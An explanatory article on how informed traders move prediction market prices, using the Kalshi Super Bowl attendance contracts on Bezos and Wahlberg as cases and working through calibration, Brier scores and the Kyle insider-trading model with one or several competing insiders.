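# How informed traders move prediction market prices, and why a large crowd is not enough

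## What a prediction market is, and two explanations of why its prices are accurate

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. The contracts cover events such as elections, inflation figures and award shows, and many people who never trade read the prices as forecasts. In February 2026 Kalshi, a federally regulated US prediction market, offered a contract on whether Amazon founder Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. Bartlett and O’Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, counted 888,006 of these contracts traded in the week before the market settled. The price of YES fell from roughly 70 cents to 30 cents, and Bezos did not attend.

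A tip seems to have caused the fall. The Wall Street Journal's *‘Is This Insider Information?’* (2026) reports that members of a University of Miami fraternity began to bet against attendance after word of Bezos's weekend plans spread through the house. Two of the bettors traced the tip to Bezos's stepson, a member of the fraternity, though neither had heard it from him, and he did not trade. Within days the tip had reached at least one other campus by text message, and individual bets reached $10,000. The price record fits this account. YES opened at 62 cents on February 3, rose to 95 cents as people without special knowledge bought it, and fell to about 40 cents on February 4 as purchases of NO surged. Kalshi's public data do not identify accounts, so the only evidence linking the fraternity to the surge is the timing and what the bettors told reporters.

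### The contract and its price

Each Kalshi market has two contracts. YES pays $1 if the event happens, and NO pays $1 if it does not. In a trade at a YES price of 70 cents, the buyer of YES deposits 70 cents and the buyer of NO deposits 30. The exchange holds the dollar until the outcome is settled, then pays it to the winner. Buying NO at 30 cents is therefore the same bet as selling YES at 70, and apart from fees, one side wins what the other loses.

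Kalshi's *how to read probabilities*, a guide for the public, translates a YES price of p cents into a probability of about p%. This works because traders buy whichever side they expect to profit from, and their buying moves the price. Suppose a student who has heard the tip thinks there is a 5% chance that Bezos will attend. When YES trades at 70 cents, NO costs 30 cents and, by the student's estimate, pays $1 with probability 0.95. It is therefore worth 95 cents on average, for an expected profit of 65 cents a contract. Once buyers of NO have pushed YES down to 30 cents, NO costs 70 cents and the expected profit falls to 25 cents. When YES reaches 5 cents, the student expects no further profit and stops buying. Traders who think attendance is more likely than the price implies buy YES, and the price settles where the two sides balance.

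Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked out when that balance equals the traders' average belief. In their model a trader with wealth y, who gives the event probability q and faces a price π, buys

x = y(q − π) / (π(1 − π))

contracts, where a negative x means selling. The formula follows from logarithmic utility, the assumption that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to the trader. Demand is proportional to the gap between belief and price, so purchases and sales match exactly when the price is the mean belief, provided that rich and poor traders hold the same beliefs on average. If they do not, the price is a mean weighted by wealth. Other attitudes to risk pull the price away from the mean, though usually by less than a percentage point when beliefs span a range of ten points.

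The economist Charles Manski had prompted this work with a less favorable case in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*. Suppose traders care only about their average gain and therefore stake everything they have. At a price of 33 cents, a dollar buys three YES contracts but only one and a half NO contracts, so the two sides match only if twice as much money backs NO. If traders have equal wealth, two thirds of them then believe the probability is below 33 percent, and the mean belief could be noticeably different from the price. Few people bet all their money on one contract, so this is an extreme case. Still, the price is an approximate probability, and fees and limits on traders' capital make it less precise.

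### Who trades

Economists who study trading distinguish participants by what they know. An informed trader has a better estimate of the outcome than the current price, either from private facts, as in Miami, or from better analysis of public ones. A noise trader, for whatever reason, places orders that carry no information about the outcome. In the stock market, some of this noise comes from investors rebalancing their portfolios. A bet on a celebrity's Sunday plans doesn't serve that purpose, so Bartlett and O’Hara describe the uninformed traders on Kalshi as people who have a belief about the outcome but no specific information about it. Many of them presumably think they are informed.

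A market maker is a person, firm or program that stands ready to buy and sell and adjusts its price as orders arrive. On Kalshi, anyone can do this by leaving an offer in the order book, the public list of prices at which people are willing to trade. Whoever accepts a waiting offer is the taker. Market makers usually cannot tell which takers are informed, but they can watch the order flow, which is the quantity bought minus sold by all traders together in a period. Informed traders all want the same side and keep buying until the price reaches what they think the contract is worth, while uninformed traders buy on both sides. A long run of NO orders therefore suggests that some traders are informed, and a sensible market maker lowers the price of YES. The economist Albert Kyle built a formal model on this inference in 1985. The inference can go wrong, because uninformed traders who share an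 enthusiasm also produce a run of orders on one side.

### What it means for a price to be accurate

The usual test of prices is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. About 30% of the events that trade at 30 cents should happen. Dickerson, Shinitzky, Peer, Ben-Sachar and Gilead ran this test on about one million resolved contracts and questions in a 2026 *PNAS* study, earlier circulated as a preprint titled *The knowability of the future*. The questions came from Polymarket and Kalshi, where people trade with real money, from Manifold, which uses play money, and from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. They covered twelve domains and horizons from hours to years. Overall, events given a p% chance happened about p% of the time, even early on, when information was scarce, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically too high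 or too low.

Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, responded to the result with "Can't beat that." Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, in effect disagreed. In a sport without draws, exactly one of the two teams in each match wins, so a market that priced every team at 50% would be perfectly calibrated but give no information about which team would win. A market that priced each team as a certain winner or a certain loser and got 1% of matches wrong would be slightly less well calibrated, since its certainties would come true only 99% of the time, but it would be far more useful.

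The Brier score captures this difference. It goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. The modern version for yes-or-no events is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

A lower score is better. The market that always stands at 50% scores 0.25 on every match. The market that always stands at 0% or 100% scores 0 on 99 matches out of 100 and 1 on the other, for an average of 0.01. In the Bezos market, the price's fall from 70 to 30 cents cut the squared error from 0.49 to 0.09.

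Statisticians split the score into three parts: B = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the frequency with which events given that probability happened. Resolution measures how far those frequencies lie from the overall frequency, and so how well the forecasts sort likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the fraction of all the events that happened, so it depends only on the questions. The table compares the two imaginary sports markets with a worked example by Stephan Kolassa, in which 30 of 64 forecast events happened.

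| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every team | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Certain winners and losers, 1% wrong | 0.0001 | 0.2401 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Kolassa's example | 0.012 | 0.061 | 0.249 | 0.199 |

Nearly all of the difference between these scores comes from resolution, which requires somebody to know which events are likely. The *PNAS* result on calibration does not identify who knew. It also does not show that trading was necessary, because the pattern appeared across platforms, including Metaculus, which is not a market.

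### Errors that cancel, or a minority that corrects

In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram attributes accurate prices to a small, well-informed minority and rejects the usual explanation, the wisdom of crowds. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (2022) calls the usual explanation wisdom "of" the crowd and the alternative wisdom "in" the crowd.

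In the wisdom-of-the-crowd explanation, some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors largely cancel when the estimates are averaged. If the errors are independent and typically about 20 percentage points, the average of n estimates has a typical error of 20/√n points, which is 2 points for 100 people and 0.2 points for 10,000. Accuracy should therefore rise with the number of participants, and no participant needs to know much. A 2024 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Prediction markets and the need for “dumb money” as well as “smart money”*, describes how to do this without a market, by asking randomly chosen people for a forecast and averaging the answers. In a prediction market, trading does the averaging if the price equals the mean belief, as in the model of Wolfers and Zitzewitz.

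*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) describes a repeated finding that supporters can cite: the average of the participants does much better than the average participant. This is weaker evidence for cancellation in large crowds than it sounds, because the squared error of an average can never exceed the average of the individual squared errors. If two people give 20% and 80% to an event that then happens, their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.34, while their average forecast of 50% has a squared error of 0.25. The average is therefore certain to have some advantage whenever forecasts differ, even in a crowd of two or in a crowd where one member has all the knowledge.

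The square-root rule also requires errors to be independent, because averaging does not remove an error that everyone shares. A false rumor that the actor Mark Wahlberg would attend the same Super Bowl started in fraternities at Clemson University, spread across the country and, as The Wall Street Journal reported, set off more than $24 million in trading, more than the other 32 celebrities on Kalshi's list drew together. YES opened at roughly 77 cents and stayed near that level for days, then collapsed on the day of the game. Takers paid only 29 cents on average for YES, so most of their buying must have come during the collapse, and the volume somewhat overstates the size of the crowd that held the price up. Bartlett and O'Hara point out that Wahlberg had attended in earlier years, which may have made the rumor easier to believe.

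If the wisdom is in the crowd, most participants may know nothing useful. The few who know something buy when the price is too low and sell when it is too high, as the student in the example does, and their trades move the price toward their estimate. The Bezos market looks like this. Over its life, takers bought 518,000 YES contracts and 370,000 NO contracts, so 58% of their purchases were on the losing side. The YES buyers paid an average of 19 cents, so more than half of those contracts sold for less than 40 cents. A count of contracts would have favored attendance even though the price had already moved against it.

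The argument also works without inside information. In Christoph Siemroth's 2014 model of an election market, traders with more money acquire better information because they have more to gain from it. They also buy more, so a few of them can move the price in the right direction even when the other traders have systematically biased opinions. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) stresses that the argument does require informed traders who are willing to trade. A distortion can survive if too few of them trade against it, as apparently happened with the Wahlberg rumor.

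The two explanations overlap, since a mean weighted by wealth is still a mean even if a few rich and knowledgeable traders dominate it. They differ on what happens when uninformed people join. Suppose that 100 traders of equal wealth hold beliefs that average 30%, that 30% is the right figure, and that 100 newcomers arrive with as much money each. If the price is the mean belief, the effect depends on the newcomers' guesses. If these scatter independently around 30%, each adds a little information, however rough it is, and more of them should make the price more accurate. But if they average 70%, they raise the price to 50%, and a larger crowd of the same kind would push it higher.

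If informed traders correct the price, the same newcomers may still push it to 50% for a while. Anyone who knows that the right figure is 30% can then sell YES at an expected profit of 20 cents a contract, and will keep selling until the price is back near 30%, if they have enough money. Accuracy then depends little on the number of participants. The newcomers may even improve it, because their losses pay for the informed traders' efforts. According to the Columbia post, some of the problems of prediction markets come from a shortage of "dumb money", because without it the "smart money" cannot earn back the operator's cut. But if the informed traders are missing, short of capital or unwilling to trade, the price stays where the newcomers put it.

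## How one informed trader moves the price: the Kyle model

The student who bet against Bezos's attendance kept buying until the price matched the student's estimate. A trader with enough money to move the market would do better to stop sooner, because each purchase raises the price of the next. Market makers who suspect such a trader is present will also raise their prices faster. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) derives the equilibrium between the trader's buying and the market makers' pricing.

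Kyle's market has three parties. The insider is a single informed trader who knows the contract's value v. Noise traders together buy a random quantity u, which is independent of v and is negative if they sell on balance. Market makers know neither v nor u, and compete with one another for trades. To everyone except the insider, v is a draw from a normal distribution (the bell curve) whose mean is the opening price p₀ and whose standard deviation is s_v. The quantity u is also normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation s_u. A large s_v means the insider probably knows a lot that others do not, and a large s_u means heavy noise trading.

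Trading takes two steps. First, the insider, who has seen v but not u, orders x contracts at the same time as the noise traders place their orders. The market makers then see only the total order flow, y = x + u, and set a single price p at which they fill all of it. Competition drives their expected profit to zero, so p equals the average value of the contract given y. The insider is risk neutral, so cares only about average profit, and has unlimited funds.

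Few traders on a prediction market know the outcome. *Flexible Information Acquisition in the Kyle Model* (2026) shows that replacing the payoff with a risk-neutral insider's best estimate of it doesn't change the insider's expected profit. A trader who thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening can therefore treat a contract that pays $1 if it happens as worth 80 cents.

### The insider's order and the market makers' price

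Kyle looked for an equilibrium, a pair of rules in which the insider's order is the most profitable one given how market makers set prices, and the market makers' price is the correct estimate given how the insider trades. Suppose that market makers change the price in proportion to the order flow:

p = p₀ + λy

Here λ (lambda) is the price impact, in cents per contract. Since the noise traders' orders average zero, the insider expects a price of p₀ + λx and a profit of

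(v − p₀ − λx)x

A larger order earns the margin on more contracts but narrows the margin on every one of them. The profit is greatest where its derivative, v − p₀ − 2λx, equals zero, which gives

x = (v − p₀)/(2λ)

This is half the order that would bring the expected price to v. Like any monopolist, the insider limits the quantity traded to get a better price.

The market makers have to work backwards from the order flow. They expect the insider to order β(v − p₀) contracts, where β = 1/(2λ), so the flow they see is y = β(v − p₀) + u. With normal distributions, the best estimate of v is a straight line in y, and its slope is the covariance of v and y divided by the variance of y:

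λ = βs_v² / (β²s_v² + s_u²)

Substituting β = 1/(2λ) and rearranging gives λ² = s_v²/(4s_u²). The solution is therefore

λ = s_v/(2s_u) and x = (s_u/s_v)(v − p₀)

Kyle proved that no other pair of linear rules is an equilibrium. Price impact rises with how much the insider is likely to know and falls with the amount of noise trading, which hides the insider's orders. Market makers lose money to the insider on average and recover it from the noise traders, whose own orders move the price against them.

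Suppose that a contract trades at 50 cents and the insider values it at 80, with s_v = 20 cents and s_u = 1,000 contracts. Then λ is 20/2,000 = 0.01 cents per contract, so it takes 100 contracts to move the price by a cent. The insider buys 50 contracts for each cent of mispricing, or 1,500 in total. The expected price is 65 cents and the expected profit is 15 cents on each of 1,500 contracts, or $225. An order of 1,000 contracts would earn an expected 20 cents each and an order of 2,000 would earn 10 cents each, for a total of only $200 in either case.

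The actual price also depends on the noise traders' orders, which add a random error with a standard deviation of 10 cents. The price therefore lands between 55 and 75 cents about two times in three. About 7% of the time, noise traders sell so heavily that the price ends below 50 cents, even though the insider has bought 1,500 contracts.

In this model only net flow moves the price. If noise traders buy 10,000 contracts and sell 10,000, the price doesn't change. *Liquidity Premium and Investment Horizons* (2026) stresses this point in arguing that signed volume should predict returns better than total volume. In the Bezos market, however, the price of YES fell even though takers bought more YES than NO. One possible reason is that informed traders on Kalshi can also post offers, whereas Kyle's insider can only choose a quantity and accept the price the market makers set.

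### Why half the information enters the price, whatever the noise

Multiplying the two rules gives λβ = 1/2, so on average the price covers half the distance from p₀ to v. Knowing the price also halves the variance of v, so price informativeness is one half. In the example, the standard deviation of the market makers' uncertainty about v falls from 20 cents to about 14. The fraction is one half because the insider's order has a standard deviation of βs_v, which equals s_u. Order flow is therefore equal parts information and noise, and the market makers' best estimate attributes half of it to the insider.

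A single round of trading puts half of the insider's information into the price, and the insider may know only a small part of what there is to know. The outcome of a contract priced at 50 cents has a variance of 0.25 in squared dollars. If the insider's estimates have a standard deviation of 20 cents around that price, they account for only 0.04 of this variance, and the price after one round reflects 0.02. The expected Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.23. It would improve to 0.21 if the price matched the insider's estimate.

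None of these results depends on the amount of noise trading. The table repeats the example with half as much noise and with twice as much.

| Standard deviation of noise trading (contracts) | Price impact (cents per contract) | Insider's order (contracts) | Expected price (cents) | Random error in the price (cents) | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.02 | 750 | 65 | 10 | $112.50 |
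| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1,500 | 65 | 10 | $225 |
| 2,000 | 0.005 | 3,000 | 65 | 10 | $450 |

When noise trading doubles, market makers know that a given order flow is weaker evidence, so they halve its price impact. The insider then buys twice as much for the same movement in price. This exactly offsets the additional noise, so the price still removes 50% of the uncertainty. If the insider had kept buying 50 contracts for each cent of mispricing, the price would have removed only 20%. The insider's profit grows with the noise, which matters once information costs money to acquire.

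The result depends on an insider who is willing and able to trade more when there is more noise trading. Buying 1,500 contracts at 65 cents costs $975, and if the event has an 80% chance, the insider has a 20% chance of losing it all. With twice the noise, the stake is $1,950 and the chance of losing it is the same. A risk-neutral trader accepts this because the expected profit has doubled too, but a cautious one would buy fewer than 3,000 contracts, and a trader with only $975 could afford only 1,500. Kyle notes that the result would disappear if the insider were risk averse, and a limit on funds undermines it in the same way.

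Market makers must also know how much noise to expect. Suppose they keep λ at 0.01 because they haven't noticed that noise trading has doubled. The insider's best order is still 1,500 contracts, since it depends only on λ and the mispricing, but the random error in the price doubles to 20 cents. The average squared error of the price as an estimate of v is then 500 squared cents, compared with 400 if the price had stayed at 50 cents. In a single round, an unexpected crowd of noise traders can therefore make the price less accurate than it would have been without any trading.

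### Many rounds of trading

In a single round, the insider stops with half the gap between the price and the true value still open. Kyle also modeled the same parties trading repeatedly before the value becomes public. In each round, market makers adjust the latest price in proportion to the new order flow, and the insider trades in proportion to the remaining gap. Buying early now has an additional cost, because it raises the price the insider will pay later.

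If the noise trading in the example is split evenly between two rounds, its standard deviation is about 707 contracts in each. An insider who could trade in only one of these rounds would order about 1,060 contracts. With both rounds available, Kyle's equations give a first order of about 708 contracts, which raises the expected price to 59 cents, and a second order averaging 882, which raises it to almost 70 cents. Together, the two rounds of trading remove 65% of the uncertainty, and the insider's expected profit is $257, compared with $225 when all the trading happens in one round.

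As the rounds become more frequent, the model approaches continuous trading. Let t run from 0 at the start of the trading day to 1 at the end. Kyle's solution is

λ = s_v/s_u, with (1 − t)s_v² of the variance remaining at time t

Price impact stays constant at twice its single-round value, and information enters the price at a steady rate. In the example, 50 contracts now move the price by a cent, and the expected price climbs evenly from 50 cents at the open to 80 at the close.

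The insider trades slowly because no other pattern is consistent with how market makers would respond. If λ were going to fall during the day, the insider could push the price a long way early, when each trade moved it more, then unwind the position at a better average price later, when each trade moved it less. This would allow unlimited profit, so λ can't fall in equilibrium. If λ were going to rise, the insider would use up all the information early, while trades moved the price less. Market makers would then have nothing to learn from later orders and no reason to move the price in response, so λ would be zero when it was supposed to be high. λ must therefore be constant, and market makers set a constant λ only if they expect information to arrive at a constant rate.

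With λ constant, the insider is indifferent about when to trade, provided that the gap has closed by the end. This closing of the gap is the biggest difference from the single round, where one more contract raises the price of the whole order. In continuous trading the insider buys in small parcels, each at its own price, so buying a parcel at 79 cents does not raise the cost of those already bought at 60. Any remaining gap is therefore worth trading on, but only until the value becomes public, so all of the insider's information is in the price by the close.

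*Insider Trading with Stochastic Valuation* (Caldentey and Stacchetti, 2007) describes the insider as trading "frantically" as the announcement approaches. For each cent of mispricing, the insider buys at a rate of s_u/(s_v(1 − t)). In the example, this rate rises from 50 contracts a day at the open to 500 when a tenth of the day is left, so the insider very quickly corrects a price error that noise traders cause late in the day. But over any short interval the insider's trades are small next to the noise, and the order flow looks like pure noise to market makers. Unlike the noise traders' orders, which have no consistent direction, the insider's orders keep pushing the price toward v.

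The insider also earns more by trading continuously than in a single round. An insider who values the contract at 80 cents expects to make $325: $225 from buying at an average of 65 cents as the price rises from 50 to 80, and $100 from trading against the temporary price moves that noise traders cause. Averaged over all the values the insider might have seen, the profit is $200, which equals the noise traders' losses and is double the $100 from a single round. Trading this patiently is profitable only if nobody else has the same information.

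### A contract that pays $0 or $1

A normal distribution has no upper or lower limit, but a prediction market contract is always worth between $0 and $1. This hardly matters when the price starts at 50 cents and s_v is 20. If the price starts at 90 cents with the same s_v, Kyle's linear rule would put it above $1 about a quarter of the time. A normal distribution is also wrong for an insider who knows the outcome, because to that insider the contract is worth either 0 or 100 cents.

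*Module 1*, a Duke University lecture (Jiang, 2025), gives a small example of how pricing changes under different assumptions. The asset pays $0 or $1 with equal probability. A noise trader buys one unit, sells one or does nothing, each with probability 1/3. Suppose an insider who knows the payoff is present half the time, and then buys one unit if the payoff is $1 and sells one if it is $0. Net buying of two units can happen only if the insider is buying, so the price goes to $1. Net buying of one unit could come from either trader, and Bayes' rule gives a price of 67 cents. The first unit of net buying moves the price by 17 cents and the second by 33, so price impact is no longer constant. If the insider is always present, the order flow reveals the outcome two times in three, and trading removes two thirds of the uncertainty. Kyle's result that trading removes half the uncertainty therefore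 depends on his particular assumptions.

The game is generally much less neat without normal distributions. Kühn and Lorenz (2023) proved in *Insider trading in discrete time Kyle games* that an equilibrium always exists when the value and the noise can each take finitely many values. But the insider may have to randomize orders to avoid revealing the information, and the market makers' price may not always rise with the order flow.

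Continuous trading restores a clean solution. Back and Baruch (2004), in *Information in Securities Markets*, studied an asset worth either 0 or 1 whose value becomes public at a random moment that even the insider can't predict. Çetin (2016), in *Financial equilibrium with asymmetric information and random horizon*, later solved their model explicitly. Price impact depends on the current price p:

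λ(p) is proportional to exp(−z²/2), where a standard normal variable falls below z with probability p

The price impact of an order, λ(p), is greatest when the price p is 50 cents. It falls to 44% of that level at 90 cents and to 7% at 99 cents, so the price never leaves the range from $0 to $1. An insider who knows that the contract will pay $1 buys at a rate of λ(p)/p, which is nine times as fast at 10 cents as at 90 cents.

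Price impact falls on average over time because the price tends to move toward $0 or $1. In Kyle's model, where the deadline is fixed, a predictable fall would have allowed the insider unlimited profits. Here the announcement could come at any moment and end the insider's advantage, and the lower cost of trading later compensates for the risk of waiting.

With a random deadline, the price also never fully reflects the insider's information. It would reach the true value only if the announcement never came, so it always jumps when the announcement comes. If the price starts at 50 cents, Çetin's formulas imply that trading removes about 53% of the uncertainty before the announcement, on average. This figure doesn't depend on the amount of noise trading or on how long the announcement usually takes to come.

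Full revelation still holds when a market has a known end date, as one on Super Bowl attendance does. Çetin and Xing (2013), in *Point process bridges and weak convergence of insider trading models*, describe an equilibrium in which the total order flow finishes above a certain threshold if and only if the asset is worth $1. At any moment, the price is the probability that the flow will finish above the threshold, so it reaches $0 or $1 by the close. For a contract that opens at 50 cents, the threshold is zero. With noise trading of 1,000 contracts over the whole period, net purchases of 500 by the halfway point put the price at 76 cents, while net purchases of 1,000 put it at 92 cents.

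In Kyle's model, market makers see a batch of orders and then set a price, whereas on Kalshi they post their offers first. Kalshi is closer to the model in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985), where the presence of better-informed traders is enough to open a gap between the buying and selling prices, even if the market maker expects no profit. Back and Baruch also model this kind of market, with a single insider who chooses when to trade. The insider trades at random times to make informed orders hard to pick out. As the uninformed trades become smaller and more frequent, the equilibrium approaches that of Kyle's model. Kyle's results are therefore a reasonable guide to a busy market with many small bets, but a weaker one where a few large bets make up most of the trading.

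## What changes when several informed traders compete

Kyle's insider can stop buying when the price is about halfway to the true value in a single round of trading, or spread purchases over a day, because nobody else has the same information. In Miami, a houseful of students had heard the tip, so one who waited to bet might have found that a housemate had already moved the price.

### Insiders who all know the same thing

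Take the single round of trading again, this time with N insiders who all know the contract's value v. The price is still p = p₀ + λy, where y is the total order flow, and each insider chooses an order without seeing the others. If each of the others buys β(v − p₀) contracts, an insider who buys x expects a profit of

(v − p₀ − λ(N − 1)β(v − p₀) − λx)x

which is greatest where

x = (v − p₀)(1 − λ(N − 1)β)/(2λ)

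All the insiders face the same problem, so in equilibrium x also equals β(v − p₀). This gives λβ = 1/(N + 1). Each insider's order moves the price 1/(N + 1) of the way from p₀ to v, and on average the N orders together move it N/(N + 1) of the way.

Market makers know how many insiders there are, and their best estimate of v now has the slope λ = Nβs_v²/(N²β²s_v² + s_u²). Combining the two conditions gives

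β = s_u/(s_v√N) and λ = √N s_v/((N + 1)s_u)

The price removes N/(N + 1) of the uncertainty about v. Each insider expects to earn s_u s_v/((N + 1)√N), averaged over the values the insiders might have seen. These formulas give Kyle's results when N = 1. They are a special case of a general solution that *Strategic Trading in Informationally Complex Environments* (Lambert, Ostrovsky and Panov, 2017) derives for traders with almost any mixture of information.

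The table continues the example of a contract that opens at 50 cents and is worth 80 cents, with s_v = 20 cents and s_u = 1,000 contracts.

| Insiders | Order of each (contracts) | Expected price (cents) | Uncertainty removed | Profit of each if v is 80 cents | Profit of each, averaged over all values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 65 | 50% | $225 | $100 |
| 4 | 750 | 74 | 80% | $45 | $20 |
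| 9 | 500 | 77 | 90% | $15 | $6.67 |
| 100 | 150 | 79.7 | 99% | $0.45 | $0.20 |

Four insiders would all be better off if they all bought less, but none of them gains by doing so alone. If one of them cuts an order from 750 contracts to 375, the expected price falls from 74 cents to 71 and the margin rises from 6 cents to 9. That trader earns the wider margin on only half as many contracts, however, and makes $33.75 instead of $45. The other three earn it on their full orders and make $67.50 each. A monopolist has more reason to hold back, because no other insider shares the benefit of the better price.

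Most of the improvement comes from the first few competitors. With one insider, the expected Brier score was 0.23, and it could fall no lower than 0.21. Four insiders bring it to 0.218 and nine to 0.214, so the next 91 can lower it very little. A competitor with worse information improves the price less. In one case that Lambert and colleagues solve, one trader knows v and a second has an estimate whose error is as large as the original uncertainty. The price then removes 57% of the uncertainty, compared with 50% for the first trader alone and 67% for two traders who both know v.

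The falling profit limits how many insiders a market can support. Someone who paid $10 for the information would come out ahead on average against three rivals but lose money against eight. Competition also reduces the amount each trader stakes, from $975 for a single insider to $385 each for nine, so a limit on each trader's funds is less of an obstacle. Risk aversion can be a bigger obstacle than it is for a single insider, because each of the nine puts up 77 cents per contract for an average gain of 3 cents. By the demand formula of Wolfers and Zitzewitz, a trader with logarithmic utility who thinks the event has an 80% chance needs about $2,950 of wealth to want 500 contracts at 77 cents, but only about $2,280 to want 1,500 contracts at 65 cents.

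### A race when there are many rounds

The difference between one insider and several becomes much larger when trading is repeated. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) extends Kyle's multi-round model to several insiders with identical information. In this version, the insiders compete aggressively and reveal most of their information very quickly. As the time between rounds shrinks to zero, all of it enters the price at once.

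In a two-round version of the running example, the single insider removes 31% of the uncertainty in the first round and 65% by the end of the second. With four insiders, solving the same game backward from the last round gives 77% and 95%. An insider who holds back from buying a contract in the first round gets only a fraction of the profit this preserves, because all four can exploit the remaining price gap in the second.

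With four insiders, each round except those near the end removes about 76% of the remaining uncertainty, however many rounds there are. If the day has 100 rounds, 94% of the uncertainty is gone after two. The four insiders then share an average profit of about $17, whereas a single insider trading over the same 100 rounds would make nearly $200. Once prices reflect the insiders' information, market makers learn almost nothing from order flow, and the price impact of a trade falls toward zero.

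When risk-neutral insiders have identical signals and trade continuously, no linear equilibrium exists, because each wants to trade before the others and no steady rate of trading can hold. Holden and Subrahmanyam conjectured this result, and Back, Cao and Willard (2000) confirmed it in *Imperfect Competition among Informed Traders*. Li (2026), in *Continuous-Time Trading with Multiple Insiders and Price Impact*, shows that a linear equilibrium does exist if insiders with the same signal are risk-averse. Li applies the result to a case close to that of a spreading tip, in which one insider knows the value from the start and a second learns it later.

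In *Risk aversion, imperfect competition, and long-lived information* (1994), Holden and Subrahmanyam found that risk aversion also leads insiders to exploit their advantage rapidly, whether or not they have rivals. In *Price and information dynamics in financial markets* (2009), Vives explains that risk-averse insiders want to buy early to avoid uncertainty about later prices. Market makers respond by making the price more sensitive to early orders. To trade patiently, as in Kyle's model, an insider must therefore have no rivals and be indifferent to risk.

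### When each trader knows something different

Competition between informed traders is much weaker when they know different things than when they have heard the same tip, as the bettors in Miami had. In an election market, one trader may have paid for a private poll while another has good data on early voting, and neither knows what the other knows.

Suppose that v is the sum of several independent pieces and that each insider knows one of them. Swift (2023) shows, in a Kyle model, that two traders with independent pieces are equivalent to one trader who holds both. The same holds for four, so in a single round, four insiders who each know an independent quarter of the total remove 50% of the uncertainty, compared with 80% if all four know everything. Nobody else is trading on the pollster's poll, so the pollster exploits it as a monopolist would and moves the price only halfway. The four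 insiders also earn an average of $25 each, compared with $20 if all four know everything.

Swift finds that the equivalence no longer holds when traders have to pay for their information. Price impact rises with the amount of private information in the market, and each competing trader ignores the cost this imposes on the others. Together they therefore buy more information than a single trader with access to all the same pieces would. This can make the price more accurate, even though it moves only halfway in response to any given piece.

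More information can even hurt the trader who gets it. Scaled to the running example, Lambert and colleagues' trader who knows v makes an average of $78, and the rival with only a rough estimate makes $17. In a second case, the first trader also learns the size of the rival's error and uses it to offset half of the rival's mistaken orders. Those mistakes now cost the rival less, so the rival trades more boldly, and market makers respond by raising the price impact of orders. The first trader's profit falls to $74 and the rival's rises to $23. Ignoring the extra information would not help, because the others would still trade as if the first trader were using it.

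Over many rounds, traders with different pieces of information can learn from one another, which gives them a reason to wait. Foster and Viswanathan studied the equilibrium for this case in 1996 without proving that one always exists. Choi and Larsen (2026) supplied the proof in *Existence and convergence of discrete-time Kyle models with multiple insiders*. In the version they set out, v is the sum of the traders' signals, which may be correlated. In each round, a trader buys or sells in proportion to the gap between their own signal and the market's current estimate of it.

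Vives explains why the result is a waiting game. Everyone can infer the total order flow from the price, but an informed trader can subtract their own orders from it and so learns more than market makers do. A trader who buys aggressively thus reveals more to competitors than to market makers, so each trader would prefer the others to reveal their information first. Insiders who share a single signal don't have this reason to hold back, because they have nothing to learn from each other.

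Traders also start to trade in opposite directions as the price gets close to v. Suppose the contract opened at 50 cents, the poll is worth another 20 cents and the early-voting data another 10, so v is 80. When the price reaches 78, it has risen 28 cents, and because the orders don't reveal which source they were based on, the price reflects an estimate of 14 cents for each. The pollster knows the poll is worth 6 cents more than this and buys, while the trader with the voting data knows the data are worth 4 cents less and sells. Most of their orders cancel, and the small remainder is hard to see among the noise trades.

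Choi and Larsen also proved that as rounds become more frequent, this model approaches the continuous one of Back and colleagues. For two traders whose signals have correlation c, the equation that describes the continuous market has a simple solution. At time t, where the day runs from 0 to 1, the share of the uncertainty that remains is

1/(1 + k ln(1/(1 − t))), with k = (1 + c)/(1 − c)

The table compares the share removed with what a single insider who held both signals would achieve.

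| Part of the day elapsed | One insider with both signals | Two insiders, c = 0 | Two insiders, c = 0.5 | Two insiders, c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9.5% | 24% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 68% | 93% |
| 90% | 90% | 70% | 87% | 98% |
| 99% | 99% | 82% | 93% | 98.9% |

Back and colleagues found that, from some date on, the price would reflect more information with a monopolist than it does with competing traders. In the table, this happens 85% of the way through the day for two traders whose signals have a correlation of 0.5, and only in the last 1.2% of the day when the correlation is 0.9. If the signals are uncorrelated, the price reflects more information with a monopolist from the start. All of the competing traders' information still enters the price by the close, but much of it arrives in the final moments. With so much information still private near the end, market makers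 become very wary, and Back and colleagues show that the market approaches complete illiquidity.

The last column is close to the result for identical information. *Imperfect Competition in Securities Markets with Diversely Informed Traders* (Cao, 1995) had also found this for correlations near 1. Competition therefore works best on information that several traders share. Two insiders with unrelated signals together make about $185 on average over the day, not much less than the $200 a single insider would make with both signals.

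### Why some traders rush and others wait

Correlation does not capture every way two pieces of information can relate. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, apply the economic concepts of substitutes and complements to information. Two pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other, and complements if each is worth more. For a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes. The temperature and the dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together, and the commuter needs both to know whether they are.

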